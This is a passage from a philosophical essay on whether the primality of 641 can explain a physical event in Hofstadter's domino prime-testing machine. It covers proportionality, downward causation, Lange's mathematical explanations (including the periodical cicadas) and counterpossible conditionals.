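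In a gas, this independence occurs naturally. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who observed that if large-scale behaviour depended on every microscopic detail, nobody could model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks. In the domino computer, a builder had to arrange it. Primeness matters to *D* because of the layout the builder chose, and in almost any other arrangement of dominoes it would make no more difference than the paint.

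### How much does conditional irrelevance establish?

Conditional irrelevance supports the contingent claim, that the number of dominoes put in was prime, but less strongly than one might hope. Woodward argues only that the higher-level explanation is *no worse* than the detailed one. A chart of all 817 lengths with the result beside each would capture how *D* depends on the row as fully as *P* does, only less concisely. Woodward says the same of a chart that lists every shade and whether the pigeon pecks at it.

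Critics think even "no worse" is too generous. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, points out that interventionists rate explanations by how many questions they answer about what would have happened if things had been different. By that standard, high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished", because they mention fewer of the features the outcome depends on. She also gives a counterexample to Woodward's earlier version of proportionality. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan matches the pecking perfectly but doesn't cover crimson. A variable whose only values are 641 and 649 would match the dominoes in the same way. Woodward accepted the counterexample and revised his principle to favour whichever available variable displays more of the pattern.

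He has two replies to the charge of impoverishment. The first is that once the coarser variable has its value, the outcome doesn't depend on the omitted features. The second is that someone must actually produce an explanation, not just be able to derive it in principle. In the mid-1950s, for example, Richard Feynman said that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory of the electrons involved. The second reply is strong for superconductors and stock markets but weak for dominoes, because a patient person with a camera could write out the history of every piece. For dominoes, then, only the irrelevance of the details justifies leaving them out.

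Another difficulty is that Woodward requires causally related variables to be free to vary independently, and nobody can change *P* without changing *N*. The only way to make a prime row composite is to add or remove dominoes. *P* therefore seems better understood as a way of sorting the possible lengths into those that leave the divisor stretch standing and those that don't, rather than as a second cause alongside length. Kim could accept that description, but he would have to give up the idea that the sorting is arbitrary, because it matches exactly what this machine responds to.

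### Can primality shut out the details?

Christian List and Peter Menzies go further than Woodward and reverse Kim's argument, so that a higher-level property can exclude a lower-level one as the cause. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, they hold that a property causes an effect only if it passes two tests. First, the effect occurs in the closest possible situations where the property is present. Second, the effect does not occur in the closest situations where the property is absent. Suppose a drug cures patients at any dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. The cause is taking at least 150 mg, which passes both tests. Taking exactly 150 mg fails the second, since 200 mg would also have worked, and taking more than 50 mg fails the first, since 100 mg would not have worked.

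List and Menzies apply the tests to an experiment by Richard Andersen's group at Caltech, which recorded single nerve cells in monkeys that were about to reach for one of eight targets. A program predicted the target from the average firing rates with 67.5 percent accuracy. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average rate, so if the cells had fired in a slightly different order, the monkey would have had the same intention and made the same movement. List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the movement and that the exact firing pattern did not. They call this *downwards exclusion*. It occurs when the higher-level relation is *realisation-insensitive*, meaning that the effect would still have occurred if the higher-level property had been physically realised in a slightly different way.

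A lower-level property can also exclude a higher-level one as the cause. If someone built a machine whose last domino stayed standing for 641 and fell for every other number, the domino would stay standing because of the row's exact length, not because that length is prime. We therefore have to determine empirically, for each system, which level contains the cause.

In Hofstadter's machine, *P* easily excludes *M*. Had the exact arrangement been different, the likeliest difference is that one piece stood slightly to the left, and the divisor stretch would still have stood. The exact arrangement therefore fails the second test. Whether *P* also excludes *N* is less clear, because it depends on how many dominoes there would have been if not 641. The operator may have been working through a list of primes and would otherwise have used 643. In that case the divisor stretch would still have stood,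 so being exactly 641 was not a cause. But if the nearest alternative is a miscount by one, the row would have had 640 or 642 dominoes. Both numbers are even, so the stretch would have fallen, and being exactly 641 was a cause along with being prime. No two primes above 3 are consecutive numbers, so the same problem arises for every prime the machine can handle.

List and Menzies let context determine which alternatives count as close, and they think special sciences usually ignore differences in physical make-up. Even so, it is odd for the row's effect on the dominoes to depend on what the operator would otherwise have done.

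In *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, McDonnell raises the more general objection that strict proportionality makes ordinary causal claims false. It would imply that hemlock did not kill Socrates, because another poison would also have killed him. Cases with a backup cause are an even bigger problem. Suppose the machine tries its loops in order and stops at the first success. Given 650 dominoes, the loop for 2 sends the signal that knocks over the divisor stretch. If it had failed, the loop for 5 would have done so a little later. By the second test, the loop for 2 made no difference, although anyone watching could follow its signal to the domino. List and Menzies deliberately set such cases aside, but their tests give the wrong answer here, and any theory of what topples dominoes ought to get this case right.

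McDonnell would keep proportionality as a virtue of explanations and drop it as a condition on causes. That seems right for primality too, but then an argument about which explanations are better does not refute Kim, who was talking about causes. Even proportionality's explanatory role is in doubt. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, applied measures from information theory and found proportionality irrelevant to whether higher-level causes or explanations can be autonomous.

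List and Menzies have a good reply to Kim's demand for causes that produce their effects. They complain that he never explains production, and that if it only means being sufficient, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his failure to become pregnant. Production looks less mysterious with falling dominoes, since we can watch each one strike the next. But the bystander asked about a domino that stayed up. No blow produced that result, and we would naturally explain it by the absence of a blow and the conditions under which one would have come, so difference-making suits the question better than pushing does.

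### The part of the answer that no one can vary

None of these accounts explains what "641 is prime" contributes. The claim is part of the model's rule for getting from *N* to *P*. It is not a variable, because intervening on a variable requires two possible values and the claim has only one. An experimenter can change the number of dominoes, and so which case of the rule applies, but cannot change the rule.

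The other accounts don't show how the arithmetical fact that 641 is prime could matter either. List and Menzies's second test would require the closest situation in which 641 is not prime, and there isn't one. Jackson and Pettit's idea works for a prime row, because such a row ensures a result that a composite row would not. But the claim that 641 is prime doesn't ensure that result, since it is still true when someone puts in 649 dominoes and the divisor stretch falls.

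Primality pushes nothing, but the explanation still needs the fact that the number is prime as a premise. Accounts of difference-making assume this fact and explain how the rest of the answer works.

### Does a program push electrons?

Computers raise the same issue on a larger scale, and two writers draw opposite conclusions from them. George Ellis, a cosmologist at the University of Cape Town, holds that software acts on matter. In *Recognising Top-Down Causation* (2012), he says that X has a causal effect on Y if changing X reliably changes Y in a given context. Loading a music player instead of a word processor changes which electrons flow through which gates, so by this definition the program is a cause. Ellis adds that a program is not a physical thing, because the same one can run on transistors, relays or water valves, and that the logic of its algorithm is "what in fact shapes the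 flow of electrons".

He describes a keystroke as a journey down and up again. Pressing a key sends electrons through the gates, and their motion produces a letter on the screen. The user sees only the key and the letter. Such a higher-level regularity exists only if low-level states that count as the same at the start lead to low-level states that count as the same at the end. The dominoes meet this condition. For example, rows of 641 and 643 both count as prime, and both leave the divisor stretch standing.

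Ellis's definition of a cause is close to Woodward's, and it supports the claim that the *layout* is a cause, because different dominoes will fall if a builder rearranges them into an adder. But the builder changes only the physical arrangement, and the abstract procedure of trial division stays the same. So the experiment shows that it matters which procedure the dominoes embody, but gives no separate evidence that the procedure itself acts on them.

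Ellis also infers from multiple realisation, the fact that several physical states can realise one higher-level state, that the lower-level physics does not drive events. But as Woodward points out, multiple realisation alone does not make the differences among those physical states irrelevant to an effect. They are irrelevant only if *every* variation that preserves the higher-level state leaves the effect unchanged. Even then, the physics may entirely drive what happens in each particular case.

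Ellis expects physicists to ask what is left for a program to do if the particles already determine everything that happens. Some of his answers don't apply to dominoes. He mentions quantum randomness, and he notes that a neutron decays in minutes when free but can last for billions of years inside a nucleus, whereas dominoes don't change their nature when someone arranges them into a computer. He also answers that structure constrains the parts, as wiring channels electrons. This is true of dominoes too, but the structure is a physical arrangement, and Kim never denied that arrangements have effects.

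Russ Abbott, the computer scientist who denies that gliders in the Game of Life do anything, writes of software in *Emergence Explained* that "the only real action is at the very lowest level". However abstract a program is, pulling the plug stops it. He calls what the program does an *epiphenomenon*, meaning another way of describing what the electrons are doing, just as "Brownian motion" describes the jiggling of a speck struck by molecules.

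Abbott replaces downward causation with *downward entailment*, which means that facts at the higher level logically imply facts about the lower one. If a pattern of cells implements a computer, then whatever mathematicians prove about computers is true of the cells. Similarly, if a layout of dominoes carries out trial division on 641, and 641 has no divisor to find, then a certain domino stays up, without any number having to touch it. Abbott insists that the higher levels are still real, partly because they allow much shorter descriptions, and that scientists who refuse to mention them develop a blind spot.

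Unlike the difference-making accounts, this proposal can include the arithmetical claim, because a premise in a deduction can be a necessary truth. But Abbott is confident about the lowest level, which leaves him open to Block's objection that dominoes are not at the lowest level either. Abbott's best example, the undecidable fate of Game of Life grids, is also stronger than the case of 641, because anyone can find out what happens to the divisor stretch by following the dominoes.

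The more serious problem is that one fact can imply another without explaining it. Here the implication holds in both directions, but the explanation seems to run only from primality to the dominoes. If the machine is working, 641 dominoes went in, and the divisor stretch stood to the end, then 641 is prime. People would build such a machine to make that inference, but nobody thinks that 641 is prime *because* a domino stayed up.

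## Can a mathematical fact explain a physical event without causing it?

Marc Lange, a philosopher of science at the University of North Carolina, thinks a mathematical fact can explain a physical event without causing it. An arithmetical truth can't push anything, but it can limit what any amount of pushing could achieve, and Lange argues that some explanations work by pointing out such a limit. If he is right, the fact that 641 is prime might show why the domino had to stay up, as well as implying that it does.

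### Strawberries and bridges

*What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) begins with a mother who has 23 strawberries and three children. She tries to share the strawberries equally without cutting any, but fails because 23 is not divisible by 3. If each child gets seven, two are left over, and she could not succeed however skilled or patient she was.

His other main example is the city of Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four areas of land. Nobody ever managed a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once, and Euler considered the problem in 1735. Whenever a walker passes through an area, she uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. So at most two areas, those where the walk starts and ends, can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four areas had an odd number, one with five bridges and the others with three each. A gunman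 who shot everyone who tried the walk would also explain why nobody completed it, but a bulletproof walker could then have succeeded, whereas the arrangement of the bridges made the walk impossible for any walker.

Laws of nature also make things impossible, but Lange considers this impossibility weaker. The law of gravity could have been different, but 3 would still not divide 23 evenly. He calls an explanation *distinctively mathematical* if it works by showing that an outcome was more necessary than any ordinary causal law could make it.

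An explanation can use mathematics and still be causal. To explain the strength of the electric field near a long charged wire, a physicist uses an integral to add up the contributions from every part of the wire. The integral is essential, but the explanation works by describing what the charges do. Some non-causal explanations do mention causes. With 24 strawberries the mother would have succeeded, so by Woodward's test the number of strawberries was a cause of her failure. Lange accepts this, but says the number explains her failure by helping to make success impossible, not by being a cause.

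The explanations also depend on facts that could have been otherwise, such as that strawberries don't multiply when someone hands them out and that crossing one bridge doesn't make another vanish. Lange answers that the question already takes these facts for granted. If a bridge had collapsed during an attempt, the walk would not have counted as an attempt to cross the original arrangement of bridges.

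So each fact in the explanation must either be more necessary than ordinary causal laws or belong to what the question takes for granted about the task or arrangement. Lange considers the argument that planets have elliptical orbits because the distances from any point on an orbit to two fixed points add up to a constant, and a curve with that property must be an ellipse. The second claim is a theorem, but the first is no more necessary than ordinary causal laws and is not part of what we mean by a planet's orbit, so the argument fails to explain why the orbits are elliptical.

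### Why do cicadas wait 13 or 17 years?

The philosopher Alan Baker introduced the best-known example of primality explaining something in nature in 2005, in a debate about whether numbers exist. Periodical cicadas are insects of the eastern United States that live underground for most of their lives. Each brood, meaning all the cicadas on the same schedule, then emerges together to mate and die. Some broods do this every 13 years and the rest every 17. Baker asked why both numbers are prime.

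One hypothesis is that prime cycles protect cicadas from predators with cycles of their own. If a 17-year brood and a 4-year predator appear together this year, they will next do so in 68 years, because 68 is the smallest number divisible by both 17 and 4. A 16-year brood would meet the same predator every time it emerged. The University of Melbourne's *Prime time for cicadas*, an article for general readers, uses hypothetical predators with cycles of two to seven years. The table shows how many years would pass between meetings.

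| Cicada cycle | 2-year predator | 3-year | 4-year | 5-year | 6-year | 7-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 12 | 84 |
| 13 | 26 | 39 | 52 | 65 | 78 | 91 |
| 14 | 14 | 42 | 28 | 70 | 42 | 14 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 30 | 105 |
| 16 | 16 | 48 | 16 | 80 | 48 | 112 |
| 17 | 34 | 51 | 68 | 85 | 102 | 119 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 90 | 18 | 126 |

Only the 13-year and 17-year broods never meet any of these predators twice in a row.

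Lange doesn't think the predator hypothesis gives a distinctively mathematical explanation of why cicadas have prime cycles. Even if the hypothesis is true, its explanation is causal, though it uses some arithmetic. Natural selection favored prime cycles because predators ate more of the cicadas with other cycles. He thinks we get a distinctively mathematical explanation only if we narrow what is being explained to the fact that cicadas with prime cycles tend to suffer less from periodic predators than cicadas with composite (non-prime) cycles do.

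Even the narrower fact depends on more than arithmetic. The table applies only if brood and predator coincide at least once. A 16-year brood that starts one year after a 4-year predator will never meet it. If the starting years are random, the 16-year brood has a one-in-four chance of meeting the predator every time and a three-in-four chance of never meeting it. The 17-year brood meets it on every fourth emergence, whatever year it starts, so on average the two broods meet the predator equally often. Arithmetic guarantees only that the prime brood avoids the worst case, which is meeting the predator at every emergence. To show that this is an advantage, a biologist has to add a claim about the animals, for example that predators in step with a brood will thrive and multiply.

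### What biologists have found

The evidence for the predator hypothesis is weak. *Advances in the Evolution and Ecology of 13- and 17-Year Periodical Cicadas*, a 2022 review by Simon, Cooley and colleagues, reports that nobody knows of any periodical predators. In one mathematical model, however, ordinary predators whose numbers rise and fall roughly every two or three years are enough to favour prime cycles. The reviewers call the idea elegant but want it to account for predators that live underground and for cicadas that emerge four years early or late, at non-prime ages such as 9 and 21. They also note that a cicada in India has a four-year cycle and one in Fiji an eight-year cycle.

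Biologists have a better explanation of why cicadas emerge *together*. Predators can eat only so many at once, so most members of a huge crowd survive. *Chromosome-Level Genome Assembly and Annotation of a Periodical Cicada Species* describes this effect, predator satiation, as likely one of the pressures behind the unusual life cycles. But predator satiation doesn't explain why the cycle is a prime number of years, since it would work just as well with 16 years as with 17.

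Another hypothesis is that prime cycles helped broods avoid interbreeding. If a 13-year cicada mates with a 17-year one, their offspring might emerge after an intermediate number of years, without a crowd to protect them. Toivonen and Fromhage (2020), in *Hybridization selects for prime‐numbered life cycles in Magicicada*, simulated this with eleven local populations, one for each cycle length from 10 to 20 years. Four of the eleven lengths are prime, so about 36 percent of the cicadas had prime cycles at the start. In the runs without delays, predators ate 55 percent of the emerging hybrids but only 6 percent of the purebreds.

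When every population started with newborns in the same year, cicadas with prime cycles made up 74 percent of the total after 50,000 simulated years. When the populations started at random ages, the figure was 37 percent, so being prime made almost no difference. As with the predators, the starting ages matter because two even-numbered cycles never coincide if one falls in odd years and the other in even years. Adding rare 20-year spells of bad conditions, in which no cicada anywhere could emerge, put the populations back in step and raised the share of prime cycles to 74 percent again.

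So the hypothesis could work, but only if the cicadas had the right history, and Simon and colleagues doubt that they did. Genetic studies do suggest that genes have passed between 13-year and 17-year cicadas, but more than a century of mapped sightings shows no sign of the intermediate cycles that the hypothesis requires.

Cicada life cycles of 13 and 17 years may even be prime by accident. Sota (2022), in *Life-cycle control of 13- and 17-year periodical cicadas*, proposes that young cicadas have an internal four-year clock. At ages 8, 12, 16 and 20, those that are heavy enough prepare to become adults, and they emerge a year later. Faster growers are heavy enough at 12 and slower ones at 16, so they emerge at 13 and 17. Nobody has found the clock, but the proposal explains why most stragglers emerge exactly four years early or late. If it is right, the only possible life cycles would be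 9, 13, 17, 21 years and so on, and it would be less surprising that the two most common are both prime. Selection might still have favoured those two because they are prime, but it might equally have favoured them for reasons to do with climate and growth.

None of this refutes Lange, who asks only what *would* explain the cycles if the hypothesis were true. But it makes the cicadas a poor example of primality actually explaining something in nature. The domino computer is a better example of primality explaining a physical event because we know that divisibility affects what it does. Its builder designed it to respond to divisors.

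### Do the dominoes pass the test?

The primality of 641 can play the same part as the indivisibility of 23 in a different task. Suppose after the run someone gathers the 641 dominoes from the input row and tries to stand them in a rectangular block, with at least two rows and two dominoes in each row. She will fail because 641 is prime. With 649 she could make 11 rows of 59. Here an abstract property explains a physical failure without any computation by the dominoes, and by Lange's test the explanation is distinctively mathematical.

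The upright domino is a harder case because its explanation has more parts. "641 is prime" is a necessary truth. The number of dominoes in the row is contingent, but we can treat it as part of the question, as we do with the 23 strawberries. The difficult part is the claim that the network is a working prime tester, which is also contingent and so passes the test only if it is part of the question too.

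In Hofstadter's story, the bystander doesn't know what the machine is for. Anyone who answers "because 641 is prime" must therefore also tell him that the machine tests for primality, which is information about causes. By Lange's standards, this makes the answer part of a causal explanation, like the explanation of cicada life cycles by natural selection.

The builder could instead ask why the divisor stretch of this *prime tester* stays up when the input is 641. For Lange, whether an explanation is mathematical or causal can depend on what the questioner has in mind. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, someone throws a bunch of sticks into the air, and a snapshot shows more of them nearly horizontal than nearly vertical. The explanation is that there are more ways for a stick to be nearly horizontal. Lange thinks this explanation is distinctively mathematical if the questioner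 takes for granted that the throw favoured no direction, and causal if the answer has to include that fact.

But what the builder would be taking for granted depends on what "prime tester" means. If it means only a machine that identifies primes correctly, the answer adds almost nothing, because the question already contains everything except the fact that 641 is prime. If it means a machine that a mechanic would find in working order, the answer adds a great deal. One could prove as a theorem that any system with the builder's layout and timing leaves the domino standing for 641. But then the question contains a full description of how the dominoes push one another.

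A jammed spring differs from a collapsed bridge, though Lange might say that either one disqualifies the attempt. The fixed bridges only keep the task the same from start to finish, and given those bridges, the walk fails whatever the laws of nature are. The layout of the dominoes doesn't guarantee the outcome in this way. If dominoes fell at irregular speeds, a wave might reach a junction at the wrong moment and topple the divisor stretch with 641 in the row, even though every piece stood where the builder had put it.

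Lange allows some laws of nature in distinctively mathematical explanations. He argues that if you hang one pendulum from another, the pair will have at least four positions in which it can rest, and that this follows from the geometry of its possible positions and Newton's second law. He allows that law because it would govern any possible force. The domino computer, however, depends on particular facts about gravity, friction and springs, so this exception doesn't cover it.

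A smaller fact inside the run does pass the test. After 641 beats, the wave on the loop for 7 could not have been back at its starting point, because 641 beats cannot be divided into whole laps of 7, just as 23 strawberries cannot be divided into three equal shares. The same holds for every other loop in the machine. The step from "no wave was back in time" to "nothing knocked the domino over" is ordinary physics.

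So the whole explanation has a mathematical part and a causal part. Lange refuses, with good reason, to call such a mixture distinctively mathematical. If one theorem were enough to make an explanation distinctively mathematical, much of ordinary physics would qualify. For example, a drop of weightless liquid settles into a sphere partly because a sphere has the smallest surface area for a given volume.

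### The argument that runs backwards

Lange can explain why nobody thinks that 641 is prime *because* a domino stayed up. In his examples, more necessary facts explain less necessary ones. The domino might have fallen if someone had bumped the table, whereas 641 had to be prime. The upright domino is therefore evidence that 641 is prime, but it doesn't explain why.

In *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, Carl Craver and Mark Povich (2017) give a kind of backwards argument that is harder to block. They leave the arithmetic alone and exchange the contingent facts. In their example, Mary shared her strawberries equally among her three children, and 3 does not divide 23, so she didn't have 23 strawberries. This argument has the same form as Lange's, but the equal shares only give us a reason to believe that she didn't have 23, and don't explain why she didn't. In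 the same way, a walk that crossed every bridge in a town exactly once would prove that at most two areas had an odd number of bridges, but it would not explain the layout, which depends on what the town's planners decided.

The same trick works with the dominoes. One could say that there weren't 649 dominoes in the row because the divisor stretch stayed up and 11 divides 649. Someone who arrived after the run could use this argument to rule out 649, but the person who laid the row determined the number. Lange's ranking by necessity doesn't help here, since the number of dominoes and the state of the divisor stretch are equally contingent.

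Philosophers have known of a similar problem since the 1960s. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of its shadow. One can just as easily calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Many philosophers concluded that causes give an explanation its direction. Craver and Povich say much the same about Lange's examples, since the children's shares come from Mary's pile and not the other way around.

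Lange could reply that the backwards arguments fail his test, because Mary's equal sharing is not part of the arrangement being asked about. Craver and Povich answer that anyone can make it part of the arrangement by rewording the question, for example by asking why there weren't 23 strawberries in the pile *that Mary shared equally*. They don't see how Lange could allow his own presuppositions and forbid this one. They add that a question about the flagpole can be reworded in the same way. If it takes for granted the height of the pole, the angle of the sun, that light travels in straight lines and that space is flat, only trigonometry remains to explain the length of the shadow.

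In a 2018 reply, Lange roughly agreed about the flagpole but said that the rewording changes what is being explained. The new question is why the shadow has that length *if* the pole, the sun and the light are as described, and the answer is that this conditional is mathematically necessary. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't solve the original problem, because the reworded question about Mary's pile also has a necessary conditional as its answer, and that answer still sounds like evidence.

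Craver and Povich are right about where the direction of explanation comes from. The length of the input row affects what happens further along the network, but nothing in the divisor stretch affects the length of the row. The one apparent exception is an operator who puts in 641 dominoes because she wants the divisor stretch to stay up. Her wish is an ordinary cause that comes before the run, so this case also supports them. Mathematical necessity therefore cannot be the whole of these explanations, but it can still be an indispensable part. Craver and Povich agree that every mechanism has to work within the limits of mathematical possibility, and that no complete account of a mechanism can ignore those limits.

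### Causal explanations in disguise?

In a more recent paper, *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that Lange produces his examples by moving causal facts out of the answer and into the question. They illustrate this with a series of questions: why 23 divided by 3 gives 7.66…, why 3 does not divide 23 evenly, why nobody can sort 23 objects into three equal collections, and finally the question about the strawberries. They say the last questions are the same pure arithmetic as the first, with some physical details attached.

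Jha and colleagues think those details include hidden causal assumptions. Strawberries have to stay separate objects as someone hands them out, and matter must not appear or disappear. Without these facts, in their view, arithmetic would impose no necessity on the physical world. They argue that if Lange may put such facts into the question, then the electric field near the wire will also have a distinctively mathematical explanation, along with almost every other application of mathematics, and the label will mean nothing, but if he may not, there are no distinctively mathematical explanations.

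The objection is partly right about the strawberries. To explain why a mother who *started* with 23 did not *end* with three equal shares, we also have to explain why there were still 23 at the end, which depends on how strawberries behave. But we need no law about the conservation of matter to explain why 23 whole strawberries are never in three equal groups at any moment. If one of them split in two or vanished, there would no longer be 23 whole strawberries, so this would not be an exception. Lange says that even a world without causal processes could not contain such a division. The same reasoning applies to the rectangular block of 641 dominoes.

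Jha and colleagues could answer that this is just arithmetic stated in physical terms. The fact is modest, but it is about strawberries, and someone who has spent an hour moving them from plate to plate might well want to know why it is true.

Jha and colleagues' objection is much more effective against the upright domino. They distinguish background facts from causal facts on which the result depends. The walk across the bridges of Königsberg would be just as impossible if the bridges shifted by a few centimetres every few minutes. By contrast, one of Lange's favourite examples depends on how temperature varies. At any moment, two points on exactly opposite sides of the Earth have the same temperature, but a theorem guarantees this only if temperature varies smoothly from place to place. Jha and colleagues point out that it can jump sharply where two materials meet. Two matching points might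 still exist then, but the theorem would no longer guarantee them.

The regular timing of the dominoes plays the same role as the smoothness of temperature. If the pieces fell at irregular speeds, the divisor stretch might still stay up for 641, but the arithmetic would no longer guarantee it. The guarantee depends on both the arithmetic and the regular behaviour of the pieces, and that regular behaviour is a causal fact however one phrases the question.

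Holly Andersen argues in *Complements, Not Competitors* (2018) that causal and mathematical explanations can support each other. Which kind is needed depends largely on exactly which fact one wants to explain. Nothing knocked this domino over because no junction sent a signal towards it, which is a causal explanation. The explanation for why none of the nine waves got back in time is mathematical: none of the nine lap lengths divides 641, provided that the waves kept to the beat. The causal explanation needs the mathematical one as one of its steps.

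The nine remainders are enough to explain what the nine loops did. Primality becomes important when we ask whether more loops would have changed the result. Suppose the builder adds a loop for 29, then one for 31, and continues until there is a loop for every number from 2 to 640. The divisor stretch still stays up for 641. A record of the waves would show that each was partway through a lap when the last input domino fell. No added loop could have made a difference, because 641 is prime.

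## How can a truth that could not be otherwise make a difference?

Many philosophers, including Woodward, think that to explain something is to show what would have happened if things had been different. The number of dominoes in the row can explain an outcome in this way, but the fact that 641 is prime seemingly cannot, because nothing could have made 641 composite.

Philosophers call a conditional a *counterpossible* if its "if" part could not have been true. For example, "If 641 had been composite, the divisor stretch would have fallen" sounds right, while "If 641 had been composite, the divisor stretch would have stood anyway" sounds wrong. If these impressions are correct, the primality of 641 makes a difference to the domino. But on the standard theory of such conditionals, both sentences are true.

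### Is every counterpossible true?

The standard theory of counterfactual conditionals comes from the American philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On Lewis's version, "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in the possible situations with A that most resemble the actual one. We find out what would have happened with 649 dominoes by considering a run just like the real one except for eight extra pieces. But 641 is not composite in any possible situation, so a conditional that begins "if 641 had been composite" has no counterexample. It is *vacuously true*, just as a teacher without pupils can truthfully say that all her pupils passed.

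This makes the test for explanation useless. In the version Kasirzadeh (2021) gives in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, one fact explains another if both hold and the second would not have held without the first. If every counterpossible is true, any mathematical truth explains any fact. The primality of 641 would explain why the domino stands, but so would the primality of 7, and both would explain the weather.

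Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, defends the standard theory with a short argument. If A could not hold without B, then if A did hold, B would hold too. Something impossible cannot hold at all, so it cannot hold without B, whatever B is. So if it did hold, B would hold too.

Williamson's opponents usually reply with examples. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed that he could square the circle, which is impossible. The claim that sick children in the Andes would have cared if he had secretly done it seems plainly false. Williamson answers that we judge conditionals by a rule of thumb, rejecting "if A, then B" once we accept "if A, then not B". The rule works well when A is possible, but he thinks it misleads us when A is impossible.

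Williamson also says that arithmetical examples tend to fail when we think them through. *Williamson on counterpossibles* discusses a man who was asked for 5 + 7 and answered 11, but believes he answered 13. It seems false that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would have got the sum right. But 5 + 7 is 12, so if it were also 13, then 12 would equal 13, and subtracting 12 from both sides would make 0 equal to 1. The man gave 0 right answers, so he would also have given 1, and would therefore have got the sum right.

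Counterpossibles can still be useful under the standard theory. If a reliable friend says that 2 + 2 would have been 5 if Plato had been Socrates, we can infer that Plato could not have been Socrates. Mathematicians reason in the same way when they disprove a claim by deriving an absurdity from it. But to explain the domino by a counterpossible, we need some counterpossibles to be false. If they were all true, we couldn't use them to work out what depends on what.

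Some philosophers think science already relies on such distinctions. *The counterpossibles of science* examines an argument by Matthias Jenny about the theory of computation. No program can determine which formulas of basic logic are valid, which programs will halt, or which sentences of arithmetic are true. Yet experts accept that if a program could do the first, one could do the second, and they deny that one could then do the third. The paper replies that philosophers should defer only to what scientists actually do, so it matters whether this reasoning is really counterfactual. It may not be, because computer scientists have an exact notion of solving one problem with the help of a black box that answers another, and they can prove theorems about it without supposing anything impossible.

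Wilson (2021), in *Counterpossible Reasoning in Physics*, finds related reasoning among physicists, who have to work out what the world would be like if a false theory were true. But many philosophers think the laws of physics could have been different, so worlds with other laws are easier to accept than worlds with other mathematical truths.

### Changing one multiplication

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, propose treating counterpossibles like any other conditional. We choose some facts to hold fixed, change the fact in the "if" part, and work out what else would change. They think the argument about 5 + 7 holds too much fixed. Suppose John wore a green jacket for a photograph, and we ask what would have happened if he had worn a blue one. We don't hold fixed that his jacket was green and conclude that blue would have been green. Similarly,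 someone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 should stop assuming that it is 12.

Their main example is the cicadas. They aim to show that if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6, cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles. They replace multiplication with an operation they call multiplication*, which gives the usual results except that 2 and 6 yield 13 instead of 12, and they keep the correspondence between numbers and years fixed. Thirteen years would then divide into six two-year periods, so a 13-year brood would keep meeting predators with a two-year cycle, and 13 years would no longer be a good length for a life cycle. If 13 had the factors 19 and 23 instead, the life cycle would stay the same, because the model contains no predators with such long cycles.

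The change threatens to produce a contradiction immediately, because 2 × 6 is 12. Baron and colleagues handle this by trial and error. They make the change, hold part of arithmetic fixed, and check whether a contradiction follows. If it does, they hold less fixed and try again, until they find the largest part that is consistent with the change. If several parts qualify, they choose according to the purpose of the question. They admit that contradictions may remain elsewhere, but say that we need only keep them away from the area we care about. For the same reason, they ignore most of the connections between numbers and the physical world. If every physical quantity had to change to fit the new arithmetic, gravity might change so much that galaxies would not form and cicadas would not exist.

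Kasirzadeh finds a contradiction very close to the change. If 2 × 6 is 13 and 2 × 3 is still 6, then 2 × (2 × 3) is 13. But 2 × 2 is still 4 and 4 × 3 is still 12, so (2 × 2) × 3 is 12. These results contradict each other only if we assume that the grouping of the factors doesn't matter. Without that assumption, a multiplication table with one altered entry is consistent. But then Baron and colleagues are wrong to say that multiplication* preserves all theorems apart from the disruption to 13's factors. As Kasirzadeh points out, it is no longer a theorem that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation.

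They don't discuss dominoes, but their method applies easily. If 7 times 91 were 641 instead of 637, and numbers still corresponded to beats in the same way, ninety-one laps of the seven-beat loop would take 641 beats. The wave would be back at its starting point just as the last input domino fell, and the divisor stretch would fall.

The difficulty is that the machine never multiplies. The wave goes round the loop one domino at a time, and counting the beats of 91 laps gives 637 even if we change the multiplication table. To bring the wave back on beat 641, we have to change addition too, and fit four extra beats on a loop of seven dominoes. The same problem arises with years, since six periods of two years still add up to twelve. It is harder to ignore with the dominoes because these changes affect the timing of the laps, which is what we are asking about.

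The answer also depends on how 641 becomes composite. If we gave it the factors 29 and 31, the nine-loop machine would leave the divisor stretch standing, because it tests neither. Kasirzadeh makes a similar point about the cicadas. If 13 had only the factor 1, it would not be prime either, but a 13-year cycle would still avoid predators just as well. She thinks this is arguably a smaller change than giving 13 two new factors, and she suspects Baron and colleagues of choosing the change that gives the result they want.

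They would hardly deny it, since they say openly that they are assuming the conditionals are true and looking for a procedure that gives this result. This approach is still useful because it shows what a defender of such conditionals would have to justify. But the procedure is not evidence that the domino depends on the primality of 641.

The same goes for their diagrams, which present the cicada explanation as a network of claims. Each claim has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and changing either a biological or a mathematical claim to 0 can make the conclusion 0. Treating "641 is prime" this way would give it the second value that it lacked in Woodward's models. But whoever draws the diagram chooses the equations that determine what follows from that value.

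Passing the test may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) describes a later objection by Baron himself. If 9 × 9 were not 81, we could not arrange 81 stamps in nine rows of nine. This conditional seems as good as the one about cicadas, but Baron thinks the arithmetic only represents facts about the stamps and does not itself explain anything. In *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*, Povich looks for a stricter counterfactual account, meant to exclude both such cases and the backwards arguments that he and Craver had raised against Lange.

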